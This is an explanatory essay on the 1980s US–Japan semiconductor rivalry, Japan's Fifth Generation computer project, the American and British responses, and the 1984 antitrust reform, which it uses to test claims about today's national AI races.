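# What the 1980s semiconductor rivalry between the United States and Japan shows about national AI races

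## The chip rivalry between the United States and Japan, and the claims it can test

The semiconductor rivalry between the United States and Japan was a commercial and political contest over computer chips that ran from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. American firms had built the industry, and in 1978 they made 59 percent of the world's semiconductors (transistors, integrated circuits and related devices, mostly of silicon), while Japanese firms made 28 percent. By 1989 Japan had 48 percent and the United States 43, according to Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*. They recall that many Americans saw the loss in Cold War terms, with chips as the first domino to fall. The US government responded by loosening antitrust law, negotiating over trade, screening foreign takeovers and subsidising a research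 consortium. American firms regained the lead in the early 1990s.

The chip rivalry between the United States and Japan was a technology race, a contest in which governments or firms act on the belief that being first, or staying ahead, brings a large advantage. American officials now speak of artificial intelligence in the same way, with China as the rival. Because the chip rivalry is over, historians can compare what people feared at the time with what happened, and so test claims about how such races affect policy.

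### Why memory chips suit a contest between nations

The United States and Japan fought mainly over DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the chip that holds the data a computer is working on. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, points out that one firm's DRAM is an almost perfect substitute for another's. Buyers therefore choose on price and reliability, and a newcomer needs good factories more than original designs. The microprocessor, which does a computer's calculating, was a much harder target because tens of millions of machines already ran software written for American microprocessors. Webre (1987), in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, a Congressional Budget Office study, considered that advantage nearly insurmountable.

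DRAMs also came in generations, each storing four times as many bits as the last. The 1K chip, which stored 1,024 bits, appeared in 1970, followed by the 4K in 1973, the 16K in 1976, the 64K in 1979, the 256K in 1982 and the one-megabit chip in 1985. Once a new generation matched the old one's price per bit, demand for the old one collapsed, and Irwin notes that an unprepared firm could lose its sales within months. Each new generation therefore gave challengers another chance, about every three years.

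A chipmaker had to recover the cost of research and plant for each generation in that short time, but each additional chip cost very little to make, so in a slump every producer was tempted to keep its lines running and cut prices. Prices fell steeply in 1981 and again in 1985, and American firms accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the home price. Irwin argues that such an industry will have price collapses even without predatory intent. American makers had been through a similar slump in 1974–75, before Japanese competition was significant.

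Costs also fall with practice, which economists call learning by doing. Early in a chip generation, as many as 90 percent of the chips may be faulty, and with experience the share can drop below 10 percent. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) used quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992 to estimate that costs fell by an average of about 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output.

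An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a race. Suppose a Japanese and an American firm make the same chip. Each firm's cost is $10 a chip once it has made a million, and falls by 20% each time its total output doubles. If the Japanese firm has made eight million chips and the American firm two million, their costs are $5.12 and $8. At a market price of $6, the Japanese firm earns 88 cents on every chip and the American firm loses $2, yet the American firm has to make more chips to catch up. A firm that foresees this has good reason to sell below cost early on to build up experience.

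Irwin and Klenow found that firms also learn from each other's production, which the example has so far left out. Another firm's chip adds roughly a third as much to a firm's experience as one of its own. Economists call a benefit that reaches people who did not pay for it a spillover. With this spillover included, the Japanese firm has experience equivalent to making 8.67 million chips, and the American firm 4.67 million. Their costs are about $4.99 and $6.09 a chip. The gap shrinks from $2.88 to $1.10, and at a price of $6 the American firm loses only nine cents a chip.

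Irwin and Klenow found that learning spread between firms in different countries as easily as between firms in the same country, so a government that subsidised its own producers was also, in part, helping their rivals. They also found that Japanese firms learned no faster than others. They had no cost records and inferred costs from prices and market shares, so the exact learning rates depend on their model of competition. In only two of seven DRAM generations did they find evidence that making one generation taught a firm to make the next, and the effect was weak. This weakens an argument the American industry relied on, that a country that lost DRAMs would go on to lose other chips as well.

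### How Japan rose

In 1975 a senior member of NTT, Japan's telephone company, visited IBM and saw what he took for a one-megabit chip, when the newest chip on the market held 4 kilobits. Fransman (2009), in *The VLSI Research Project, 1976–1980*, treats that visit as the immediate cause of the government's best-known chip programme. VLSI stands for very large scale integration, which means packing a great many transistors onto one chip. Langlois and Steinmueller likewise find that Japanese firms thought they were weak beside IBM and did not think they were about to overtake anyone.

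The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba into a joint laboratory to work on chipmaking technology, and left products to each firm. MITI's successor, METI, puts the cost at about 73 billion yen, of which the state paid 29 billion. *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project*, from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, gives nearly the same figures. Estimates of the subsidy in dollars range from about $150 million, which *Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025) gives as the usual figure, to Irwin's $200 million.

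How much the project achieved is still in dispute. Negrine and colleagues credit it with advances in electron-beam lithography, a way of drawing very fine circuit patterns, but they also report that the firms did not send their best people. METI estimates that government subsidies to the five firms between 1973 and 1984 never exceeded 0.5 percent of their sales. The ministry is describing its predecessor's work, but it has no obvious reason to play it down. In contrast, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, claimed in 1983 that Japan's government had directed between $507 million and $2 billion to the industry from 1976 to 1982. Irwin calls the formal support "modest at best" beside comparable American programmes, which were mostly for defence.

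Investment explains more of Japan's gains. From 1978 to 1985, Japanese chipmakers put about 28 percent of their sales into plant and equipment, while American chipmakers put in 16 percent. The Japanese firms were large electronics companies with bank backing, so they could keep building through a recession. Most American sellers were merchant producers, which make chips to sell to other firms, and they lacked that support. They were cautious about adding capacity after the slump of 1974–75 and could not fill the orders when demand surged in 1977 and 1978. Japanese firms had the capacity to fill them, and by 1979 they held about 40 percent of the market for 16K chips. The same thing happened with the 64K chip in the recession of 1981–82, when Japanese firms took 70 percent of the market. They also had a strong home market. Consumer electronics absorbed 47 percent of the chips sold in Japan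 in 1984, compared with 8 percent in the United States, and formal quotas had kept foreign chips out until 1975.

Quality also mattered. In 1981 a Hewlett-Packard representative reported at a conference that the company had found far fewer defects in Japanese 16K chips than in American ones. American producers hotly denied this but later conceded it. Fifteen American firms had made the 4K DRAM, but by the mid-1980s all but two of the merchant producers had left the DRAM business.

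### Which market share?

Published market shares for these years differ widely, mostly because they count different firms. The main difficulty is whether to include captive producers, which make chips for their own machines, because IBM was one and was also the largest chipmaker in the world. *Final Market Share Estimates* (1989), by Dataquest, the market research firm that most writers on the period rely on, leaves them out. Webre includes them, as do Langlois and Steinmueller. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of trade protection, counts only what American merchant producers sold in the American DRAM market.

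| Chips and firms counted | Earlier share | Later share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All semiconductors, captive producers included | 1978: US 59%, Japan 28% | 1989: US 43%, Japan 48% | Langlois and Steinmueller |
| Integrated circuits, captive producers included | 1975: US 75%, Japan 15% | 1986: US 55%, Japan 40% | Webre |
| All semiconductors, captive producers left out | 1981: US 51%, Japan 35% | 1988: US 37%, Japan 51% | Dataquest |
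| All semiconductors, firms not specified | 1975: Japan 28% | 1988: Japan 52% | METI |
| DRAMs, world market | 1978: US 70%, Japan under 30% | 1986: US 20%, Japan 75% | Irwin |
| DRAMs, American market, US merchant producers only | 1975: 100% | 1986: 5% | Cato Institute |

In 1986, American firms had 55 percent of the market or 5 percent, depending on which market is meant. Their share of DRAMs fell by any measure. Langlois and Steinmueller reproduce figures showing that Japan's peak share rose from 41 percent of the 16K generation to 71 percent of the 64K, 92 percent of the 256K and 96 percent of the one-megabit chip. But DRAMs made up only about 7 percent of American chip purchases in 1985. The American share of all chips fell more slowly, and the size of that decline depends a good deal on how one measures it.

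Exchange rates also distort the comparison, and Japan's overtaking of the United States in 1986 was largely a result of the dollar's fall. Dataquest's figures show Japan passing the United States in total sales that year, by 46 percent to 42, but the dollar fell from 238 yen in 1985 to 167 in 1986. Japanese chip revenue rose by 40 percent in dollars, but fell by about 2 percent when converted back into yen at Dataquest's rates. At the 1985 rate, Japanese firms would have sold about $9.9 billion of chips in 1986, well short of the American $12.8 billion. This estimate is rough because Japanese firms priced some of their exports in dollars. The strong dollar of the early 1980s had also made Japan look smaller than it was.

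### The main events, 1976 to 1998

- 1976: MITI and five Japanese electronics firms begin the VLSI project.
- 1977: American merchant producers found the Semiconductor Industry Association.
- 1982: Japan starts its Fifth Generation computer project, as its firms come to dominate the DRAM market.
- 1984: Congress reduces the antitrust risk for firms that do research together.
- 1986: Washington and Tokyo sign the Semiconductor Trade Agreement.
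- 1987: President Reagan announces 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports.
- 1987: American chipmakers set up Sematech, a research consortium with federal money.
- 1988: Congress lets the president block foreign takeovers that threaten national security.
- 1992: American firms regain the lead in world chip sales.
- 1996: The trade agreement lapses, and the two countries' chip industries agree to form a joint council.
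- 1998: Sematech opens an international arm to foreign chipmakers.

### Four claims about technology races, and how to test them

The chip rivalry provides evidence on four claims that people make in debates about AI. How much any one policy measure proves depends on who asked for it, what reason they gave, and whether it would have come anyway under Ronald Reagan's general programme of lower taxes, lighter regulation and freer trade. These factors often support different conclusions.

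One claim is that a country which believes it is declining deregulates, removing or weakening legal limits on what firms may do. In AI, people recommend deregulation as well as predicting it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, begins its list of measures with removing "red tape". The claim is hard to test on the 1980s because Reagan took office in January 1981 already promising to cut regulation, months before chip executives began their regular trips to Washington. A looser rule for chipmakers supports the claim if its sponsors named Japan as the reason and if it went beyond what other industries were getting. A rule that officials were relaxing for everybody would offer little support. New restrictions that officials adopted because of Japan would count against the claim.

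One claim about industrial policy, government action meant to strengthen a chosen industry, is that perceived decline, the belief that one's country is losing its lead, pushes governments towards subsidies and protection. Supporters of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip plants in the United States, did argue for it as an answer to China. The claim is easier to test on the Reagan administration, because its officials were at first reluctant to intervene. They gave chip executives a cool reception in 1981, and in 1982 the trade representative, William Brock, advised the industry association against a formal complaint, partly because American firms still had about twice Japan's share of the world market. The administration's general outlook therefore cannot explain why it later paid subsidies and negotiated market shares.

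Lobbying may explain why the chip industry won government help, and this can be tested. Merchant producers stood to gain from higher chip prices, and Robert Noyce, a founder of Intel, reportedly spent a fifth of his time in Washington in the early 1980s. IBM, which both bought and made chips, was wary of a trade fight. The test is to compare chips with industries such as textiles and cars, which Irwin names as the most notable recipients of American trade protection. If those industries got similar help without any talk of a technology race, good organisation may account for the chip industry's success.

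The third claim is that fear drives policy whether or not the fear is accurate. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warned that talk of a race carries risks separate from those of an actual race. Testing the claim requires cases where beliefs differed from measurements, and the chip rivalry has several. American chip output fell by 19.4 percent between 1984 and 1985, and many analysts blamed Japan. World output fell by 13.2 percent in the same year, so Webre attributes about two-thirds of the American fall to the worldwide slump. A 1987 government projection showed the American share falling well into the 1990s, but the actual share in 1993 was 15 percent higher than forecast, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 1994. In January 1991, the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Gains Ground in World Chip Market* reported the first American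 gain in world share since 1979, but analysts still doubted that the decline was over.

This evidence is inconclusive. The measures prompted by fear may have helped to make the forecast wrong, in which case the fear was reasonable. But for several years the fear led to no action. When executives warned Robert Strauss, President Carter's trade representative, that the Japanese were coming, he reportedly answered "So?" If Washington acted only once companies reported losses, that favours the simpler explanation that policy responds to measured harm.

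The last claim is that pursuing primacy, meaning being the leading country rather than merely having the technology, crowds out safety and cooperation. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this for AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which teams competing to finish first skimp on precautions. In the chip industry, the relevant safety questions concerned the chemicals that workers handled and the gases that plants released. Evidence that firms or officials tightened safety rules at the height of the rivalry, or that the rivals shared research, would count against the claim. Evidence for it is harder to find, because a rule that nobody wrote leaves few records, and an administration that disliked regulation might have left chip plants alone even without Japanese competition. The most useful evidence would be documents showing that somebody weighed a specific precaution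 against the need to keep up with Japan and dropped the precaution.

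## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the American response

In 1982 MITI, the ministry behind Japan's VLSI chip project, began a ten-year effort to build computers for artificial intelligence. It called them the fifth generation because engineers counted four earlier ones, built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. Within two years the United States and Britain had started programmes of their own. The episode is a good test of the claim that fear drives policy whether or not the fear is accurate, because the American officials who used the Japanese project to win money from Congress had looked into it and thought Japan was on the wrong track.

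### What MITI launched

Japanese computer makers had long followed American and British designs, and MITI wanted original research. Shapiro (1992), an Israeli computer scientist who had visited the project in its first year, recalled a hope that the project would also answer the charge that Japan only exploited knowledge from abroad. MITI and Japan's computer companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo. The schedule allowed three years for early research, four for building the parts and three for assembling a prototype.

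According to Time's *The race is on to build fast, "intelligent" machines*, the project's goals included a scanner that could tell 100,000 pictures apart, enough to read written Japanese, and a machine that could translate Japanese with 90 percent accuracy from a vocabulary of 100,000 words. The planners wanted a prototype that made between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second, at a time when a typical workstation made about 100,000.

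MITI's planners chose an unusual method, logic programming. A logic program is a set of statements that the machine takes as true, and running the program means proving something from them. Suppose a programmer enters three facts: Yui is Mio's parent, Ken is Mio's parent, and Aya is Ken's parent. The programmer also enters a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The programmer can then ask for Mio's grandparents without writing out how to find them. The machine tries Yui, finds no parent on record for her, goes back and tries Ken, and reaches Aya. Two processors could check Yui and Ken at the same time. The planners bet that machines with very many processors could search large stores of facts in this way.

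MITI's project was not expensive. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million, and the staff at about 100 young engineers. Other accounts give a little under 57 billion yen but only about $320 million. The dollar figures differ because the yen roughly doubled in value against the dollar during the project and the conversions use different rates. The project cost about 5.4 billion yen a year, a quarter of one percent of what Japan's electronics and communications industry spent on research in 1990. Over ten years it used about a seventh of what IBM spent in 1982.

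### Feigenbaum's warning and the founding of MCC

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, returned from a visit to Japan alarmed. He had helped invent expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge through many if-then rules, and MITI was now targeting his field. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book arguing that Japan was about to pull far ahead in artificial intelligence, which Americans had invented. *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), a magazine extract from the book, began with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu and the idea that knowledge is power. Feigenbaum told *Time* that the United States was "squandering its lead at the rate of one day per day".

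The fullest account of what followed is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history based on interviews with the officials involved and on their papers. Many computer scientists called Feigenbaum "chicken little", but members of Congress took him seriously. He told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable, and suggested the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's sponsor of long-range research, as one of the bodies that could respond. DARPA had funded his own research for years, so he had an interest in recommending it, though he may have been sincere.

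Michael Dertouzos, who directed the computer science laboratory at MIT, was just as worried. He believed the Japanese had modelled their project on MIT's work on machines with many processors and would be quicker to turn that work into products. He wrote to the presidents of American computer companies. Partly in response, William Norris, chairman of Control Data, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando early in 1982.

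That meeting led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a private research consortium in which competing firms pooled money and staff. It opened in September 1983 with nineteen member companies. Each company paid a fee to join, initially $150,000 and later $1 million, and then chose which of four programmes to fund: computer-aided design, computer architecture, software, and chip packaging. Firms that funded a programme had exclusive use of its patents for three years. Members put about $300 million into MCC over its first eight years. IBM and AT&T stayed out, perhaps because the Justice Department had recently pursued both under antitrust law. Congress reduced the antitrust risk for research ventures in 1984.

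Japan was a real cause of MCC, but the firms were concerned with more than artificial intelligence. Their stated purpose was to compete with the joint research of Japanese government and industry, a method the VLSI project had made famous well before ICOT existed. In 1982 forty American firms founded the Semiconductor Research Corporation, which paid for chip research in universities. The Pentagon had begun its own programme for faster military chips in 1979, two years before MITI announced the Fifth Generation. American companies and officials were therefore already responding to Japanese chips, and the Fifth Generation made that response more urgent.

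### DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

Strategic Computing was the largest American response. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on it, well over twice the cost of the Japanese project. The idea came from Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. He thought the budget cuts of the 1970s had left good researchers idle, and that chips, computer architecture and artificial intelligence were all ready for rapid progress. In the autumn of 1981 he took the idea to DARPA's new director, Robert Cooper, just as the Japanese were unveiling their plans.

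In his first written proposal, of September 1982, Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years and gave competition with Japan as the reason. He argued that Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade and must not do the same in artificial intelligence, "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". The comparison was weak. Japanese firms had won the DRAM market by investing heavily and making a standard product reliably, but AI had no standard product because nobody knew how to make a thinking machine.

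The official reason for the program changed with the audience. Cooper wanted military uses he could show to Congress, and in Kahn's draft of May 1983 the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the rival. The published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with "critical problems in defense" and the chance to exploit recent advances in computing. In it, DARPA promised an unmanned reconnaissance vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help naval commanders plan battles.

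In Congress, however, Japan was the best argument for the programme. Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper in April 1983 that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. He pointed to cars and microchips, and urged DARPA to spend much more than the $50 million it had requested for the first year. Cooper and Kahn had by then visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind in computing and had chosen the wrong technical path, but Cooper used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told Roland and Shiman, adding that he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for this argument. Congress approved the programme, and Reagan signed the law in December 1983.

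Cooper was speaking about a decade later and may have overstated his own shrewdness. Others were plainly sincere, including Dertouzos and Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, who were both especially worried about the Fifth Generation. But the drafts fit Cooper's account, since DARPA kept much the same research agenda while changing the named rival from Japan to the Soviet Union. Japan probably did not give DARPA the idea for Strategic Computing, and Reagan's defence build-up might have paid for some of it anyway. Fear of Japan made the money easier to get and may have increased the amount. This supports the claim that inaccurate fear can drive policy, but it also shows that officials can use a fear they do not share.

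Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed in the early 1980s over the risk of nuclear war, objected that the programme's research would lead to machines that decided for themselves whom to kill. Its members asked how a computer would recognise friendly troops, or women and children, in its path. Their opposition did not slow the programme and, by Roland and Shiman's account, improved its standing in the Pentagon. This slightly supports the claim that the pursuit of primacy crowds out safety, though the Cold War was probably a bigger factor than competition with Japan.

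Two members of a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advised the Pentagon, doubted that artificial intelligence was as ready as DARPA believed. They were Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, the president of the defence research company MITRE. Brooks feared that bright young scientists would waste years on problems nobody could yet solve. The panel reported in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money.

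### Britain's Alvey programme

Japan affected British policy most directly, because it had invited Britain to take part. In October 1981 the Department of Industry sent a group of academics, civil servants and business people to the conference where MITI presented the Fifth Generation. ICL, the main British computer maker, had been negotiating with Fujitsu to survive, and its experience suggested that Japanese companies would cooperate only in narrow areas agreed firm by firm. The group advised Britain to imitate the Japanese programme instead of joining it.

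John Alvey, a technology director at British Telecom, chaired the committee that drew up the British plan. The programme named after him ran from 1984 to 1990 and cost about £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million and industry the rest. It supported research on chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and human-computer interaction. The government's stated aim was to reverse the decline of Britain's information technology industry. That decline had begun before the Fifth Generation project, which prompted Britain to act on it. The government turned down an offer to cooperate mainly because it expected poor terms, and it was not seriously aiming for first place.

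### What the projects delivered

When ICOT finished its main work in 1992, it had built five parallel computers and written software for them, including a database system, a legal reasoning program and an automated theorem prover. It had not built the general translating machine that had impressed Time, and its computers did not sell. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly that Sun workstations and machines with Intel chips overtook ICOT's specialised hardware. MITI offered to give the software away, even to foreigners.

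Logic programming also suited parallel machines less well than the planners had hoped. To keep many processors in step, the project's programming languages made the machine commit to one line of search and drop the others. In the family example, a machine that committed to Yui would never find Aya. Committing to one line made programs easier to run in parallel, but it gave up much of the appeal of logic programming, which was that the machine would find any answer that followed from the facts. Kahn had described a related difficulty in his 1983 draft. Engineers can divide a numerical calculation between processors in advance, but the shape of a search through facts and rules becomes clear only as it runs.

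The project did fairly well as a research programme, the standard by which scientists evaluated it, but less well in the market. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both hardware and software, and for its great gains in speed from parallel processing. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the planning was the most valuable part because it brought Japan's leading experts together and spread their conclusions through Japanese industry. Shapiro was also well placed to assess the project, since a language he invented on his 1982 visit had shaped its software.

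The Fifth Generation project did not give Japan the lead in artificial intelligence that Feigenbaum had predicted. In June 1992 the New York Times ran a story about it under the headline "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation". Drawing on that story, Watkins, an economist at San José State University, credits the project with a more modest benefit, which was training hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science. This is many more than Ishikawa's figure of 100, and may include engineers who worked on the project inside the companies.

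Strategic Computing also missed its main goal. DARPA's planners had wanted an unmanned vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. They estimated that it would need an expert system applying 7,000 rules a second, while existing systems managed 50 to 100. Computer vision advanced far too slowly, and DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Researchers also failed to build a general-purpose expert system. By the early 1990s DARPA had quietly dropped machine intelligence as the goal and moved its effort to fast numerical computing.

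Other parts of the programme succeeded. Programs for recognising speech and understanding written language met or exceeded the targets of the 1983 plan, and the navy used two expert systems from the programme for planning. DART, a program that scheduled military transport, reportedly saved enough money in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything DARPA had spent on artificial intelligence under the programme. DARPA also let university researchers have their own chip designs manufactured through a service called MOSIS. It paid for early computers with thousands of processors, although the best-known firm making them, Thinking Machines, later stopped making hardware.

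Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed because its parts never joined into one system. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their history, attributes the failure to timing, arguing that many of the goals were out of reach in the 1980s whatever DARPA did. The Japanese results make timing the more likely explanation, since ICOT organised its work quite differently and also failed to build a thinking machine. Neither programme gave much attention to computer networks, which changed computing more in the 1990s than any of the goals the two programmes pursued. Kahn had helped to invent the internet's basic protocols, yet DARPA kept networking out of Strategic Computing until the late 1980s.

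### DeepSeek and the American lead in AI

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It roughly matched o1, a leading model from the American company OpenAI, on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had put the computing cost of the final training run for R1's underlying model at under $6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. A week after the release Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen compared R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that had shocked Americans in 1957.

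Investors worried that cheaper models like DeepSeek's R1 would need fewer Nvidia chips, while politicians and AI companies worried that the United States was losing its lead. Both groups had better evidence than Congress had in 1983, when the Fifth Generation was still a plan with a list of targets. R1 was a finished product that American engineers could test within hours of its release.

American AI companies soon used the Chinese threat to argue for policies they wanted. In March 2025 they sent the White House advice on its coming AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's warning that in a global competition "policy decisions will determine the outcome". OpenAI cited DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked the government for relief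 from state AI laws and continued freedom to train models on copyrighted work.

AI companies had wanted both of these before DeepSeek became famous, just as Kahn had wanted more money for computer research before he heard of the Fifth Generation. In both cases, people used a new foreign threat to support an existing request. Kahn asked for public money, while OpenAI mostly asked for fewer legal limits, so the same kind of fear can support either industrial policy or deregulation.

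Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks the case for fewer rules fails even if the competition is real. He points out that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months, and argues that such a short-lived lead is not worth a permanent loss of safety. A reasonable reply is that if the lead is only a few months, a rule that delays American companies by a few months could remove it, and those months might matter a great deal if the leading models were speeding up research on the next ones. The strength of both arguments depends on the size of the gap, and published measurements of it differ.

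Abiri's figure comes from Stanford University's AI Index, which used a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It covers January 2024 to February 2025, so it is now old. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to calculate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity.

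The results differ partly because Raschka's scores combine many kinds of task, and a model can be close to the best on average while lagging in a demanding speciality such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The two measurements are also nearly two months apart, and a single release can change the gap. Percentages and months are even harder to compare, because the conversion depends on the rate of progress. If the best model's score rises by 12 points a year, a rival three points behind is three months behind. If it rises by 24 points a year, the same gap is only six weeks.

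Raschka and Epoch AI were also comparing open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind by Raschka's calculation, so China was ahead by that measure. Chinese companies may also have closed models better than Kimi. But the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released, so their real lead is probably longer than a comparison of public models suggests.

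Chinese models were close behind in 2026, and the alarm over DeepSeek had a much firmer basis than the alarm over the Fifth Generation. Epoch AI's estimate of a six- or seven-month gap may be the most useful figure for security policy, because anyone, including criminals, can download an open-weight model. If the gap stays that size, defenders have roughly that long to fix the weaknesses that the best closed models can find before attackers everywhere have a model that can find them too.

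## The loosening of antitrust law in 1984

In January 1983 Joseph Alioto, a lawyer who specialized in suing companies under antitrust law, wrote to the chairmen of the firms behind MCC, the research consortium that American computer makers had formed in response to Japan, and threatened to sue them. MCC's founders became some of the keenest campaigners for changing the law, and in October 1984 President Reagan signed the National Cooperative Research Act, which reduced the legal risk for competitors that did research together. The Act is the best evidence from the chip rivalry that perceived decline leads to deregulation. Its sponsors cited foreign competition as the reason for it, and it passed the House 417 to 0 and the Senate 97 to 0. But it changed much less than members of Congress implied in their speeches.

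### The legal risk before 1984

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has long read the Act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up markets, as illegal per se, so firms cannot defend them by pointing to benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. In the early 1980s an executive who broke the law risked three years in prison, and a company risked a fine of $1 million. Anyone who lost money through an illegal agreement could also sue for three times the loss, plus lawyers' fees.

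Rivals that do research together avoid paying twice for the same experiments, but they may also have less incentive to compete. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, summarise the economic theory. When one firm's research helps its rivals a great deal, each firm does too little alone, and firms that set their research budgets together spend more. Joint budgeting lowers spending when little of the benefit reaches rivals.

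American carmakers had given regulators a reason to worry about joint research. The Justice Department accused them of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the devices, which would raise the cost of cars without increasing sales. The companies settled in 1969 and promised not to obstruct the technology. Sylvania brought Kodak a camera flash that needed no battery, and Kodak agreed to develop it only if Sylvania kept it secret from other camera makers. General Electric accepted similar terms for its own flash. Kodak's rival Berkey Photo sued, and in 1979 an appeals court held that a jury could find the secrecy illegal, since General Electric had kept a useful product off the market for two years to suit Kodak. But it also held that joint development was not illegal per se.

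Wright (1986) found in *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, a study in a Berkeley law journal, that no court had ever held joint research itself illegal. The Justice Department had never challenged a venture that did only research, and in 1980 it had published a guide explaining that much joint research was lawful. Its officials told Congress that uncertainty was stopping firms from forming ventures, but could not name a venture it had stopped.

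Their failure to find an example does not settle the matter, because a venture that lawyers talk a company out of leaves little trace. MCC's founders reported that many companies had hesitated to join for fear of a lawsuit. Those that did join, however, kept their money in after Alioto's letter. Several law professors told Congress that the courts were already lenient, and one, Joseph Brodley, thought businesses avoided joint ventures because such ventures were hard to manage.

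### What Congress changed

In the *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, the U.S. Congress told courts to judge every joint research venture under the rule of reason, considering its effect on competition in research. It also limited successful plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses, plus interest and legal costs, and allowed ventures to recover legal fees from anyone who sued them frivolously or in bad faith.

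To get the lower damages, a venture had to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing its agreement, giving only its members' names and the nature and aims of the research. The government then had 30 days to publish a short notice. Officials did not approve or reject the venture, and its members did not have to show that the research would have benefits. The rule of reason applied whether or not they notified the agencies.

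A hypothetical example shows why the size of the damages mattered. Suppose a joint laboratory is worth $20 million to its members, and their lawyers see a one in ten chance that a court will wrongly rule it illegal and find that it did $100 million of harm. With triple damages, the expected cost is $30 million, so the firms drop a useful project. With single damages, it is $10 million, so they go ahead.

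Lower damages also make collusion more attractive to dishonest firms. Suppose some companies secretly agree to slow down their research, gain $30 million, cost their customers $30 million, and have a one in three chance of being caught. Under triple damages, they would expect to pay $30 million, which cancels the gain. Under single damages, they would expect to pay $10 million and come out $20 million ahead.

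Congress reduced this danger by excluding joint manufacturing and marketing from the Act, along with exchanges of price and cost information that the research did not require. Wright still thought ventures could qualify too easily and proposed limits on their size and duration. He also saw a paradox in a law that reduced competition between American firms to make them more competitive abroad.

### How far Japan was the argument

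A House committee warned in November 1983 that the United States' share of the world's technology production had fallen from about 75 percent to about 50 percent in a decade and might fall to 30 percent in another. *An Econometric Analysis of Trends in Research Joint Venture Activity* (Link, Paton and Siegel, 2001) quotes this passage and one from April 1984, in which a committee argued that joint research could help competition, "as our foreign competitors have learned". It is hard to see how anyone could measure a country's share of the world's technology that precisely, and the forecast for the 1990s more or less extended the past decline.

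Japan was the main example in the debate over antitrust law. In June 1983, a House committee held two days of hearings titled "Japanese Technological Advances and Possible U.S. Responses Using Research Joint Ventures", according to the legislative history in IPMall's *Consolidated Legislative Intellectual Property (CLIP) 1969-1988*. Senator Dennis DeConcini was particularly concerned that Japanese law let companies do joint research on computers, microelectronics and robots. He was broadly right about the law, since MITI could approve research ventures and exempt them from Japan's antimonopoly law.

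Representative Henry Hyde, however, named Germany and France alongside Japan, and Representative Carlos Moorhead expected the Act to help steel, car and drug companies too. The Act's statement of purpose mentions research, innovation and trade but no foreign country. The idea also predated the alarm of 1983. A Commerce Department advisory committee had considered an antitrust exemption for joint research in 1979, under President Carter.

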